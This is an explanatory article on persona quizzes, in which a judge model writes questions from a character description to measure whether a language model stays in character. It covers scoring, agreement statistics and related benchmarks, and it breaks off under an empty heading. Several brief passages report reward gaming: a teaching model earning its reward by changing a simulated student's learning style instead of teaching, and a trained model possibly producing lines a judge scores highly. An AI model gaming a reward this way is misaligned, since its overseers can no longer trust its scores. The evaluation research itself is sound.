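# Testing whether a language model stays in character with questions generated from its persona description

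## Why quiz a model about the character it plays?

A persona quiz tests whether a language model stays in its assigned character. A second language model writes questions from the character's description. The model being tested, called the answering model, replies in character, and a grader compares its replies with the answers the description supports. Researchers use these quizzes because language models now stand in for people in many kinds of study and training, and the characters they play tend to change during a conversation.

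### Persona prompting

A language model works by continuing the text it receives. To make it play a character, a developer begins that text with a persona description, which gives the character's biography, traits, habits and goals, usually with an instruction to stay in role. Developers commonly put the description in the system prompt, a passage at the start of a conversation that sets how the model should behave. This doesn't change the model itself, which receives the description again before each reply, followed by the conversation so far. The character is therefore defined only by a few sentences at the start of a text that keeps getting longer.

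*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example of a persona. The whole description is that Alex, a 34-year-old IT technician with severe imposter syndrome, puts his achievements down to luck, plays them down, avoids praise, and deflects or changes the subject when someone compliments him. Imposter syndrome is the conviction that one's success is undeserved and that other people will sooner or later find out. The answering model is also told to speak as a patient in an online therapy session, without reciting Alex's background.

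Simulated patients like Alex are used to train and test counselling systems before real patients use them. Simulated students do the same for tutoring software and teacher training. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) see simulated participants as most valuable where real ones are hard to recruit, such as students with a particular severity of ADHD. Social scientists use simulated respondents in questionnaires and behavioural experiments. In games and interactive fiction, the character is the product.

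All of these uses require the model to stay in character. Leins and colleagues point out that the results of a usability test are meaningless if a simulated beginner starts answering like an expert halfway through the session. Abdulhai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simulated student was easily talked into a learning style that suited the teacher better. The teaching model could then earn its training reward by changing the student's learning style instead of teaching.

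### Persona drift

Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from its assigned character as a conversation goes on. The standard example comes from simulated therapy. A model given the description of a depressed patient sounds depressed at first, but after a few turns of sympathy from the therapist, sometimes only one, the patient sounds cheerful. Abdulhai and colleagues describe such patients as instantly "cured". A counselling system that practised on them could learn that a single kind sentence is enough to end depression.

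A model can also drift out of character by copying its conversation partner. In one sample conversation, a model plays Deborah Jenkins, who has lived in West Virginia all her life. Her partner praises the parks and trails of the Duluth area. By the third reply, the model is repeating the partner's sentence about them word for word, as though Deborah lived there.

Researchers only partly understand why models slip out of character. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tracked how much weight a small Llama 2 model placed on its system prompt while it wrote, and found that the share dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They hypothesize that this drop causes the slips. Abdulhai and colleagues point to training as another cause, because tuning models to be helpful and harmless often makes them cheerful too, which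 makes it harder for them to play a depressed or disagreeable character.

Newer models still drift out of character. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD. Repeating the full description at intervals lowered the rate of drift by 35–38%, but none of the five remedies they tried eliminated it.

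Some authors use the same term for a model's movement away from its default personality as an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models moved furthest in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, and only slightly in coding. But *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found that some of them moved substantially. A persona quiz tests whether a model keeps to an assigned character, though departures from the character and from the default personality may overlap. If a model playing a patient suddenly turns cheerful, it may have fallen back into its assistant manner.

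Some changes in a character are reasonable, since people change their minds and patients recover. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that scoring a character against a fixed description may penalise shifts that a real person would have good reason to make.

### Three places to check consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues define three checks. All of them rely on a judge model, a separate language model that writes the questions, grades the answers, or does both.

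Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a character's lines that a judge model rates as compatible with the persona description. The judge model reads one line at a time, without the rest of the conversation.

Line-to-line consistency is the share of a character's lines, after the first, that contradict none of its earlier lines. It doesn't use the persona description.

For the remaining check, the tester asks the answering model questions outside the conversation. Each of these probe questions has an answer key, which is the answer the grader treats as correct. The quiz score, which Abdulhai and colleagues call Q&A consistency, is the share of the model's answers that match the key. If a tester asks five questions after each of ten turns and 45 of the 50 answers match, the score is 0.9.

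One of their sample characters, Ethan Thompson, shows how much the first two checks can miss. According to his description, he grew up in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, and works as a sustainability coordinator at a brewery. In his opening line, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue non-profit. Strictly, this is not drift, since the character was wrong from the start. His next four lines are about the non-profit and its programmes, and he never mentions the brewery. Those lines are consistent enough that a line-to-line comparison would find few faults. The prompt-to-line check caught his first two lines but passed the other three, giving him a score of 0.6, because the judge model reads each line on its own and a remark about wilderness education suits an environmentalist.

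### What a quiz adds to a transcript

A quiz lets the tester ask about parts of the persona that a conversation may not cover. In the sample therapy session that Abdulhai and colleagues print, Alex speaks five times, about dread, his father's worrying and the fear of exposure. He never mentions his job or age, and the therapist never gives him a plain compliment. The transcript therefore doesn't show whether the model still treats Alex as an IT technician or how he would respond to praise.

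The answer key also helps, because checking whether a reply matches "IT technician" leaves far less room for error than deciding whether a free remark fits a description, which takes interpretation. In Alex's session, the judge model made at least one odd decision about such a remark. It marked a feeling of living on "borrowed time", with everything about to come crashing down, as not fitting his description, though many readers would call that feeling typical of imposter syndrome.

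A quiz can also repeat the same question at different points in a conversation. Li and colleagues let two chatbots talk to each other for eight rounds. Afterwards, they replaced the partner's message in each round with a fixed probe question and had the model answer again, so the test didn't affect the original conversation. They asked one chatbot, which had been told always to reply in French, what to do in London as a tourist, and a language-detection program gave its reply a score between 0 and 1. Because the question stays the same, a falling score reflects the longer conversation rather than a change of subject.

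Transcripts can also yield regular scores. Leins and colleagues had four judge models rate every four-turn stretch on an 18-item clinical scale of ADHD symptoms. But few invented characters have a validated scale for observers, as ADHD does.

A test can also repeat questions without an answer key. In *SPASM* (2026), the model answers probe questions before the conversation starts and again at later turns, and drift is the distance in meaning between the earlier and later answers. If Ethan named the Pacific Northwest as his home both times, he would show no drift by this measure, but both answers would be wrong under a key taken from his description.

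A model's answers to direct questions may not reflect how it behaves in the rest of the conversation. Citing earlier work, Leins and colleagues note that models can keep giving in-character answers to direct questions while their unprompted behaviour drifts.

The technique comes from research on summaries. In two 2020 papers, *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis) and *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab), programs wrote questions from a machine-written summary and looked for the answers in the source article. If the answers differed, the summary was probably wrong. One summary in *FEQA*, for example, said the world's oldest person died on March 5, 1898, which was her date of birth. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) explains that questions written from the source test instead how much of it the summary has kept. A persona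 quiz works this way, with the description as the source. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used generated questions to test language models themselves. One model wrote half a million questions, another answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies.

*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) argues that turning a passage into a question is much easier than answering the question without the passage, which is a reason to trust questions that a model writes from a text. The question writer has less of an advantage in an open-book quiz, where the answering model also has the persona description.

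### Questions, rubrics and agreement

The answer to a factual question is in the persona description. A behavioural question is about what the character would do in a situation the description doesn't mention, so whoever writes the answer key has to infer the answer.

| | Factual question | Behavioural question |
|---|---|---|
| Question to Alex | What do you do for a living? | A senior post opens in your department and a colleague urges you to apply. What do you do? |
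| Answer key | IT technician | Hold back, on the grounds that others are better qualified |
| Source of the key | Stated in the description | Inferred from his habit of playing down his achievements |

The two are easy to confuse. A question about how Alex takes a compliment seems to be about behaviour, but the persona description already contains the answer.

Open-ended questions often have no single correct answer, so the grader works from a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score level. For the question about the senior post, a reply might score 5 if Alex holds back and credits his record to luck, 3 if he reluctantly agrees to apply, and 1 if he applies confidently.

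Since judge models make mistakes, researchers compare their grades with people's. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two graders reach the same verdict. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who classified 20 recordings of fetal heartbeats as normal or abnormal and agreed on 17, or 85%.

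Two graders would agree on some cases even if both were guessing. Fleiss' kappa, which works for two graders or more, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters*). Together, the obstetricians gave 15 "abnormal" verdicts out of 40, so chance agreement is about 0.53 and kappa is 0.68.

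Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely when nearly all verdicts are the same. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* includes an item on which eight raters reached 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027. A judge model that passes almost every line can produce the same gap, and Abdulhai and colleagues report both figures for their judge.

Rank correlation compares orderings instead of verdicts. For example, if ten models are ranked once by quiz score and once by human readers, Spearman's version equals 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Values near 0 mean that the orders are barely related.

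## How does a judge model turn a description into a quiz?

Abdulhai and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) print the prompts behind their quiz, so a reader can trace how a description like Alex's leads to a score. Their judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, is an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. It writes the questions and the answer key, and later grades the answers. The models that play the characters are much smaller, with two to eight billion parameters. In a further run on 30 conversations, Llama-3.1-70B played the characters as well as writing and grading the quiz.

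### Writing the questions

The judge model receives the persona description and a short instruction to write a new "fact-based" multiple-choice question with five choices, address it to the character in the second person, and supply the correct answer. It labels the question "Question:" and the correct answer "Answer:" so that a program can separate the two and pass on only the question. For Alex, the judge might write "What do you do for a living?" with the choices electrician, IT technician, accountant, nurse and teacher, and list IT technician as the correct answer.

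Under the second-person rule, every question addresses the character directly ("What do you do?" rather than "What does Alex do?"), however the description is written. Alex's description is in the second person ("You are Alex"), Ethan's is a third-person biography, and the simulated students describe themselves in the first person.

Each call to the judge produces one question. The researchers call it five times per persona, each time adding the questions it has already written to the prompt. Without that list, five identical prompts could easily yield five questions about Alex's job. Even with it, the judge could still ask both "What is your occupation?" and "Which field do you work in?", because the instruction doesn't tell it to cover different parts of the description. The instruction also doesn't tell it to start with the parts that matter most.

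Five questions cover much of Alex's description, which is three sentences long. Ethan's description has more than 300 words and includes his father's old trade, his degree, the folk band he plays in, and his partner's name, age and job. A five-question quiz could easily miss the brewery where he works, which is one of the facts he gets wrong in his opening line.

The judge writes the question, the answer key and the wrong options in a single call that includes the persona description. For a question about Alex's job, it only has to copy two words from the description to write the key. But no later step checks the key, so a mistake in it affects every grade for that question. The instruction also doesn't require the wrong options to be plausible.

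### Answering in character

The answering model receives a prompt that names its role and its conversation partner, followed by the persona description, the conversation so far and one of the five questions. The prompt includes an instruction to answer "based on your conversation above so far". The model gets each question in a separate prompt that leaves out its earlier quiz answers, so it can't use one question to answer another.

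In the therapy sessions, the prompt instructs the patient to stay in character, talk naturally and not repeat the description. The quiz prompt leaves out all three instructions. The researchers could hardly have kept the last one, since answering a factual question about the description means repeating part of it. But the change gives the model a different task. In the quiz it picks one of five ready-made answers, while in a session it has to come up with something Alex might say.

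Abdulhai and colleagues are less precise about when the model takes the quiz. Their formula sums over every turn, which implies that the model answers all five questions after each of the character's lines, but they describe the quiz only as taking place "during dialogue". *SPASM* asks three questions at predefined turns. One is about the character's motivations and goals, chosen because the authors expect these to stay stable over a short or medium-length conversation.

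### Grading the answers

Abdulhai and colleagues use the judge to grade the multiple-choice quiz, although a program could check whether two letters match. They do this because the answers are sometimes badly formatted, and because the answering model's reasoning sometimes supports one option while its stated answer is another.

The judge model is given the tested model's answer and the key, and is prompted to answer YES or NO to whether they match. The prompt doesn't include the question, the five options or the persona description. This keeps the task small and works well when both texts contain "IT technician". But if the key is only the letter B and the tested model replies that it fixes computers for a living, the judge can't tell whether they match, because the prompt doesn't show what B stands for.

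The prompt also gives no rule for answers that contradict themselves, although these are one of the reasons for using a judge. Suppose the model explains, in character, that Alex would change the subject after a compliment, but then picks the out-of-character option in which he thanks the speaker warmly. The judge has to decide whether the explanation or the choice counts as the answer, without seeing the other options.

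In the quiz, YES means that two answers match, which makes one mistake from the prompt-to-line check less likely. In that check, YES means that a line contradicts the description, but the judge sometimes seems to have answered as if it meant that the line fit. In one printed sample, a college student who likes to connect ideas across subjects discusses Zeus with a teacher. For three of the student's five lines, the judge wrote that the line suited this learning style and then answered YES. The sample's score is 0.4, or two lines out of five, so those three verdicts apparently counted as contradictions.

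The samples also suggest that the researchers used prompts other than the printed ones. In the therapy conversations, the judge gives its verdict first and uses YES to mean that the line is consistent, which is the reverse of the printed prompt-to-line instruction.

### Calculating the score

The quiz score is the average of all the judge's verdicts:

quiz score = (1 / TK) × Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

T is the number of turns at which the model takes the quiz, and K is the number of questions. The correct answer to question k is aₖ, and the model's answer at turn t is âₜₖ. J is 1 if the judge decides that the two answers match and 0 otherwise. aₖ has no subscript t because the questions and correct answers stay the same throughout the conversation.

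Suppose that Alex answers five questions after each of his first three lines, so that K = 5 and T = 3. The questions and verdicts here are invented:

| Probe question | Answer key | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do you do for a living? | IT technician | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How old are you? | 34 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What do you put your successes down to? | Luck | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Your manager asks you to present a project that went well. What do you do? | Suggest that a colleague present it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
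| You fix a fault that had stumped the whole team. How do you explain it? | You happened to look in the right place | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Matches** | | **5** | **4** | **2** |

Eleven of the 15 answers match, so the quiz score is 11/15, or about 0.73.

This average hides the decline. Alex's scores fall from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.4 over the three lines, but a model that scored 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 would also average 0.73. In a longer conversation, a character could answer every question correctly for the first 20 lines, drop to two out of five for the last ten, and still average 0.8. *SPASM* also condenses each conversation into one number, the area under the curve of drift over time, but it plots the curve as well.

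Guessing also raises the score. A model that chose at random among the five options would average 0.2. Kappa's correction for chance works here too, and lowers Alex's score from 0.73 to (0.73 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.67. Abdulhai and colleagues report the uncorrected average.

The 15 answers come from five questions, each asked three times, so they aren't 15 separate pieces of evidence. A model that gives Alex's age correctly after his first line will probably do so after his third. Adding turns shows more of how the character changes but doesn't test more of the description.

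### What the answers are based on

The paper's definition of the score doesn't quite fit its prompts. The definition says âₜₖ is the answer "inferred from the full dialogue history" up to that turn, and Abdulhai and colleagues repeat the phrase on their project page. Taken literally, this means the answering model sees only the transcript and has to work out the character's job, age and habits from it. But the printed prompt also includes the persona description, so the model can look up answers there.

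Someone who read only Ethan's conversation would conclude that he works for a search-and-rescue non-profit, and the judge would mark that wrong. A model that also has his description can find his brewery job there and answer correctly. Someone who read only Alex's transcript couldn't answer the question about his job at all, but a model can look it up in his description.

The same uncertainty affects the example Abdulhai and colleagues use to explain the measure. A patient's description includes social anxiety and a habit of avoiding crowds, but halfway through the conversation the patient starts to sound enthusiastic about big parties. Abdulhai and colleagues expect the patient's answer to a question about social settings to depart from the description, which would lower the score. That would be very likely if the model answered from the transcript alone. In the open-book version, the model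 also sees the description, and it may follow either that or its own enthusiastic remarks. The instruction to answer from the conversation makes it more likely to follow the remarks, but a multiple-choice question whose key comes straight from the description may well have the opposite effect.

So the quiz as printed measures whether the model still answers according to the description after the conversation, not how much of the persona comes across during it.

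The authors also describe the questions as probes of both the description and the developing conversation, but the question-writing prompt contains only the description and the earlier questions. The model receives the conversation later, when it answers the questions. The quiz therefore can't test details that a character makes up during the conversation. For example, Alex tells his therapist that his father was a worrier who always imagined the worst. If Alex later described his father as carefree, the line-to-line check might catch the contradiction, but no quiz question would ask about it.

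### Factual and behavioural questions in one quiz

The instruction calls for fact-based questions, but Abdulhai and colleagues report that some of the judge's questions were about what the character would do in a particular situation. They mention this in a single remark beneath the prompt, and don't say how many such questions there were or which characters got them. The judge's required format labels the question and the answer, but not the type of question. The results give one quiz score for each model and task, without separating the two types.

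The wording of the instruction may be part of the problem. "Fact-based" can mean that the description states the answer, or only that the question draws on facts in the description. A question about how Alex would react if asked to present his project is fact-based only in the second sense.

The descriptions probably matter more. Ethan's contains enough names, places and jobs for dozens of factual questions. The simulated students' descriptions contain very little biography. One describes an elementary school pupil who learns best from stories, asks for short anecdotes and finds that they help with remembering causes and details. Once a judge has asked about the pupil's level of schooling and preferred way of learning, it has little left for new questions except habits and hypothetical situations. If this is right, the characters in open-ended conversation mostly answered questions about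 facts, while the students mostly answered questions about how they would learn or behave.

That would make scores from different tasks hard to compare. The students had the highest quiz scores, which the authors attribute to the structure of teaching conversations. But the students may also have taken a different kind of quiz.

Alex's invented results show how much the mix of questions can change the score for the same model and conversation. He gets eight out of nine (0.89) on the three factual questions and three out of six (0.5) on the two behavioural ones. If the judge had asked for his name and condition instead of the behavioural questions, and he had answered correctly each time, his score would have been 14/15, or 0.93. If all five questions had been behavioural and he had again got half the answers right, it would have been 0.5.

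A researcher could deal with this by setting a fixed number of questions of each type and reporting two scores. This would require one more label in the judge's output.

### The quiz as a training reward

Abdulhai and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama to be more consistent. They used proximal policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model step by step so that it produces more of what earns a reward. Any of the three consistency measures could supply the reward, a number between 0 and 1 for each line the character speaks. With the quiz as the reward, Alex's first line in the table would earn 1.0 and his third 0.4.

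The researchers chose prompt-to-line consistency. They argue that it captures human judgement most reliably, although by their own figures the judge agreed with people more often, on average, about line-to-line consistency. They also chose it because it takes less computation, and far less than the quiz. In a 60-line conversation, the character speaks 30 times, so the prompt-to-line check needs 30 calls to the judge. A five-question quiz after each of those lines needs 150 answers from the model in training and 150 grades from the judge. The judge already needed more hardware than the rest of the system. In one configuration, it occupied two H200 processors, while everything else needed only one.

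The quiz might also have been a weak reward. The prompt-to-line check grades a line directly, but a line can affect the quiz only through the model's later answers. If a question is about Alex's job, the model can copy the answer from the description, whatever Alex has just said. A good line and a bad one would then earn the same reward, so the model would not learn to prefer the good one.

Where a line did affect the answers, the training might encourage the wrong kind of line, because the safest way to keep the answers on track is for the character to restate the description constantly. Alex would then start every other sentence with "As an IT technician". Prompt-to-line consistency doesn't rule this out either. One sample character, a social work student named Anaís, opens three of her five lines with "As a social justice advocate" or "As a first-generation college student" and scores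 a perfect 1.0.

A quiz that isn't used in training can still help check the result. The researchers planned to compute all three measures for the trained models on 40 new conversations, but they report only prompt-to-line consistency, which rose from 0.66 to 0.90 for the simulated patients. Because this measure was also the reward, some of the rise may come from the model producing lines that the judge scores highly rather than staying in character better. A higher quiz score would have been some evidence against this explanation, because the model was never rewarded for its quiz answers.

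## What does a correct answer to a factual question show?

What a correct answer shows depends on who answers the question and which text they have in front of them. Take the question about Alex's job, with "IT technician" as the key:

| Way of asking | Who answers, and from which text | What "IT technician" shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open-book | The answering model, from the persona description and the conversation | Reading: the model found the job in the description and answered as Alex |
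| Conversation only | The answering model, from the conversation, after the tester removes the description | Retention: the job came up earlier, and the model still answers as Alex |
| Outside reader | Another model, from the transcript | Expression: Alex's lines made his job clear to someone who never saw the description |

Since Alex never mentions his job in the printed therapy session, only the open-book quiz can produce the right answer without luck. If he had told the therapist that he spends his days repairing colleagues' laptops, all three methods could do so.

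The last two methods are most useful together. If the outside reader finds Alex's job in the transcript but the answering model gets it wrong, the fact was available and the model failed to answer as Alex. If neither can identify the job, the conversation probably never mentioned it, and the wrong answer isn't a sign of drift.

### The open-book problem

The quiz in Abdulhai and colleagues' paper is open-book, so a high score is weak evidence that the model stayed in character. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) object more generally that separate questions test only whether a model can recall its profile.

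A low score is more informative, because models do sometimes stop using a description they still have. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play well-known fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The description stayed in the system prompt throughout, and even the longest dialogues fit within each model's context window. Still, a judge model rated the replies as matching the character's background less and less. The decline was steeper when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they interviewed the character. The judge rated free replies, though, and a model might still answer a short question about the character's job correctly.

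### Removing the description

Without the description, the model can copy only from the conversation. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied a software fault that created this condition in Paul, a personal assistant that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. The model received Paul's persona description only on the first turn of each session. On later turns, it still received the whole conversation, but the system prompt contained only the standard instructions of the software that Paul ran on.

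Fraile Navarro tried to reproduce the fault in 40 sessions. Each began with the description, continued with one or more automated status checks without it, and ended with a message from a user. In 37 sessions the model replied wrongly, for example by treating Paul as somebody else. This never happened in 20 comparison sessions where the model received the description on every turn. The conversation could also keep the model in character for a while. When an exchange with a person that was full of detail about Paul replaced the status checks, the model didn't treat Paul as somebody else in any of 20 sessions.

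In another ten sessions without the description, the user's message didn't mention Paul's name, and the replies gave no sign that the model had dropped the character. But when Fraile Navarro asked one factual question directly about its identity, the model identified itself as Claude in all ten.

A model can fail a conversation-only question because the conversation doesn't contain the fact, or because the model has the fact but no longer speaks as the character. Fraile Navarro describes the second case as an identity that is "represented" but not "enacted". The study covers only one model and one software system, so other models may stay in character for more or less time.

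### Asking an outside reader

Several researchers have used a language model to work out from a transcript who is speaking. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o wrote profiles of the speakers in 298 dialogues, with instructions to rely only on the dialogue. Two of the authors rated how well the text supported 50 of the profiles, and even the more subjective parts averaged over 4 out of 5. *From Personas to Talks* (2025) applies the idea to personality. A model estimates trait scores from a persona and from a dialogue written for that persona, and the researchers compare the two sets of scores.

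An outside reader can also answer correctly by guessing. In *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (2025), a small Llama model read a conversation and picked one attribute of a speaker from a list of ten. Five of the ten were correct, so a random choice would have been right half the time.

A reader may also invent what the transcript leaves out. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person had no support in those facts. The average was 27% for the present and 59% for the apartment. Some of these tasks practically require invention, so a reader allowed to answer "the conversation doesn't say" would probably invent less. Without that option, a reader of Alex's session would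 have to name a job and might guess correctly.

The outside reader also mustn't see the description. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) have a judge model infer a character's stance and style from its replies, but they base the judge's answer options on the target persona. Their method checks whether a reply fits a known character, which is easier than working out the character from the reply.

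### Questions the description can't answer

If the description answers every question in a quiz, the quiz can't distinguish a model that keeps to the description from one that also makes things up. Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?*, addressed this problem with SimulateBench, an early benchmark with 65 characters from four television series, including *The Simpsons* and *Breaking Bad*. The characters' profiles average 3,277 tokens (word fragments), or several pages each.

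GPT-4 wrote the 8,400 multiple-choice questions, and people wrote and checked the answer keys. The printed prompts ask GPT-4 for a questionnaire about "a person" and don't include a profile. Many of the questions, such as how many siblings the character has, therefore have no answer in a given character's profile. For those, the correct answer is "There's not enough information to answer this question", which is an option on every question.

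GPT-4 also had the highest overall accuracy of the ten models tested, at 0.77. Its results differed sharply between the two types of question:

| Questions about | Answer in the profile | No answer in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed traits, such as age | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Social roles | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Relationships | 0.97 | 0.06 |

These figures come from a single character, apparently Homer Simpson, since the paper lists the same overall scores under his name elsewhere. The decimals fit a quiz of 142 questions. If so, GPT-4 got 89 of the 90 answerable questions right but only 20 of the 52 unanswerable ones, and the score of 0.06 would be one correct answer out of 16.

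One question was about Homer's religion, which his profile doesn't mention. GPT-3.5 chose "Christian", as anyone who has watched the series might, since the family goes to church. Only a model that keeps to the profile would choose "not enough information". If the profile had mentioned his religion, a correct answer wouldn't have shown whether the model used the profile or its training data about the series.

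A model can also do well on unanswerable questions by marking too many questions as unanswerable, so its scores on answerable and unanswerable questions are hard to interpret separately. On social roles, GPT-3.5 got 88% of the unanswerable questions right, far more than GPT-4, but only 56% of the answerable ones.

Whether inventing a detail is a mistake at all is debatable. A real man knows how many siblings he has, and a simulated patient who replied that there wasn't enough information would sound like a machine. When Alex tells his therapist about his father's worrying, he improves the session by adding something that isn't in his description. Kim and colleagues even lower a character's score for evasive replies, because they leave nothing to check. Whether to penalise invention depends on the purpose. An invented anxious father would make a game character richer, but he would spoil an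 experiment that compares patients with and without a family history of anxiety.

The SimulateBench scores are outdated. They cover the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and nine other models that are just as old. Newer benchmarks have kept the extra option but mostly use it for things the character couldn't know, rather than for gaps in its biography.

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 real and fictional characters in this way. A model playing Shakespeare, for example, has to say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, it gets a multiple-choice question about who taught her to play, and the correct choice is "I cannot answer that question". GPT-5.5 recognised the limits of its characters' knowledge in 87% of the yes-or-no questions but declined to answer only 45% of the multiple-choice ones. The figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash were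 94% and 64%.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how well the models recognise these limits, because the correct yes-or-no answer is always "No", so a model that always said no would score 100%. GPT-5.5 seldom failed when a historical character was asked about a modern invention such as the smartphone. Most of its failures were on questions about named people like Beth Harmon. When it denied knowing such a person but then chose the true answer to a question about them, it almost always got the same fact right when it played that person. It was therefore using knowledge from its training, not inventing an answer as a model does when it makes up a number of siblings.

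Giving a model more text can make this worse. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, put 4,386 questions about characters from eight novels to GPT-5 mini, again with an option to decline. Some questions were about things the character could know at that point in the story, and others were about things the character couldn't:

| What the model had to work from | Correct answers when the character could know | Correct refusals when the character couldn't |
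|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36% | 38% |
| Profile plus passages retrieved from the novel | 64% | 10% |
| Memories limited to what the character could know | 68% | 81% |

If the benchmark had contained only answerable questions, the retrieved passages would have looked like a clear improvement. A persona description can cause the same problem if it contains something the character doesn't know. Suppose Alex's description added that his manager secretly plans to promote him. An open-book model that mentioned the promotion would be out of character, even though its answer matched the description.

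### Changing a fact and asking again

A tester can also check where an answer comes from by changing the description. If the tester changes Alex's job to electrician and the model's answer changes from "IT technician" to "electrician", the model is using the description. This check matters most for famous characters, whose biographies a model may have learned in training. *FURINA* (2025) counts errors separately for established and made-up characters for the same reason.

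Xiao and colleagues edited Homer's profile, changing only his birth year, education, race or surname each time. They adjusted the affected questions and answer keys and gave the quiz again. They then measured how much a model's accuracy varied between versions, dividing the standard deviation by the mean to compare strong and weak models. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, staying between 0.75 and 0.77 for the three birth years they report. The accuracy of LongChat-7B, a small open model, fell from 0.48 to 0.36 when Homer's education changed from high school to middle school.

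But a steady average score doesn't show that a model used Homer's new birth year, because only a few of the questions depend on it. If GPT-4 had given his original age every time, its average would hardly have changed. The tester needs a separate score for the questions whose answers have changed.

A more informative test replaced the surname "Simpson" with "Keams" or "Bedonie". GPT-3.5 then stopped calling Homer a Christian and chose "not enough information". Its accuracy on unanswerable questions about fixed traits rose from 0.58 to 0.74 and 0.79, which suggests that the famous name had been prompting it to answer from memory. The evidence is thin, because the larger rise amounts to about four questions and GPT-3.5 still answered "Christian" when the surname was "Nguyen". GPT-4 didn't improve, and the paper gives two different starting scores for it, 0.47 and 0.21.

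Wang, You and colleagues (2026) use a newer version of this test in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*. They hide the names of characters from 16 novels and have a judge model rate, from 1 to 10, how consistent the replies remain. In English, the smallest model they report, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 7.38, and Qwen3-8B scored 8.67. They also reverse parts of the description, or remove the parts relevant to a scene, to see whether the replies change when they should.

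Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found a way to allow for guessing. Each of 480 scenes has a twin that differs in a single fact, such as what someone has hidden and where. The score is

net use = share of replies with the scene's own fact − share of replies with the twin's fact

A model that ignores the text and always guesses "the warehouse" will be right in one scene of a pair and wrong in the other, so it will get only half the answers right. A persona quiz could use the same method with two versions of Alex, one an IT technician and the other an electrician.

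In Zhang's scenes, the character can't perceive the fact, for example because the speakers use a language the character doesn't understand. A good model should therefore score near zero. Eleven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) averaged 67 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 72 for speech out of earshot. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4. These four used the fact about 99% of the time when the character was allowed to know it, so they weren't just refusing to answer.

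Input layout made a large difference for some models. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only how the prompt arranged the information about the scene. A persona quiz may be just as sensitive to layout, so a tester comparing two models should give both the description in the same format, and preferably repeat the test in other formats.

### Questions that test something else

Answering some factual questions requires skills that have little to do with playing a character. For *Know Thyself*, a paper from the TrustNLP workshop, Bhat, Shukla and Karande (2025) compiled 104 questions about a persona and its world and 55 about a subject area, such as air travel, gym equipment or video games. They selected the questions from drafts written by three language models.

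Many of the questions about the persona are puzzles, such as what the character's surname would be with its letters reversed, or how many birthdays the character would have had by now if they came every five years. A model that fails the surname puzzle may have the right surname but be bad at spelling backwards. On questions about name, age and gender, GPT-4o answered 75% correctly with a plain prompt and 82% when it could review and revise its answers.

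The answer format mattered even more for a weaker model. With a list of possible answers to choose from, Mixtral's accuracy rose from 39% to 75%, while GPT-4o's rose from 75% to 79%. The personas were the same in both conditions, so most of the gap between the two models came from the format rather than from differences in their knowledge of the characters.

The questions about subject areas have the opposite problem. One asks why people should bring a towel to the gym, which a model can answer without any persona. All the models did well on these questions. On open-ended questions about the same subjects, different personas gave very similar answers, and GPT-4o's varied least. When asked which features of games frustrated them, its personas complained about paying to win and constant charges for extras.

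A tester can find questions that don't test the character by putting them to the same model without a persona description. If the model does as well without the description as with it, the tester should leave the question out of the score. Luz de Araujo and colleagues include a comparison of this kind in their long dialogues.

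## How can a question about what a character would do have a right answer?

Alex's description doesn't mention team meetings, but anyone who has read it can guess how he would behave in one. He avoids praise, so if his manager praised him in front of the team, he would probably try to shift the attention elsewhere. Depending on the question, inferences like this may lead to one action, several, or none in particular.

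### From a trait to an action

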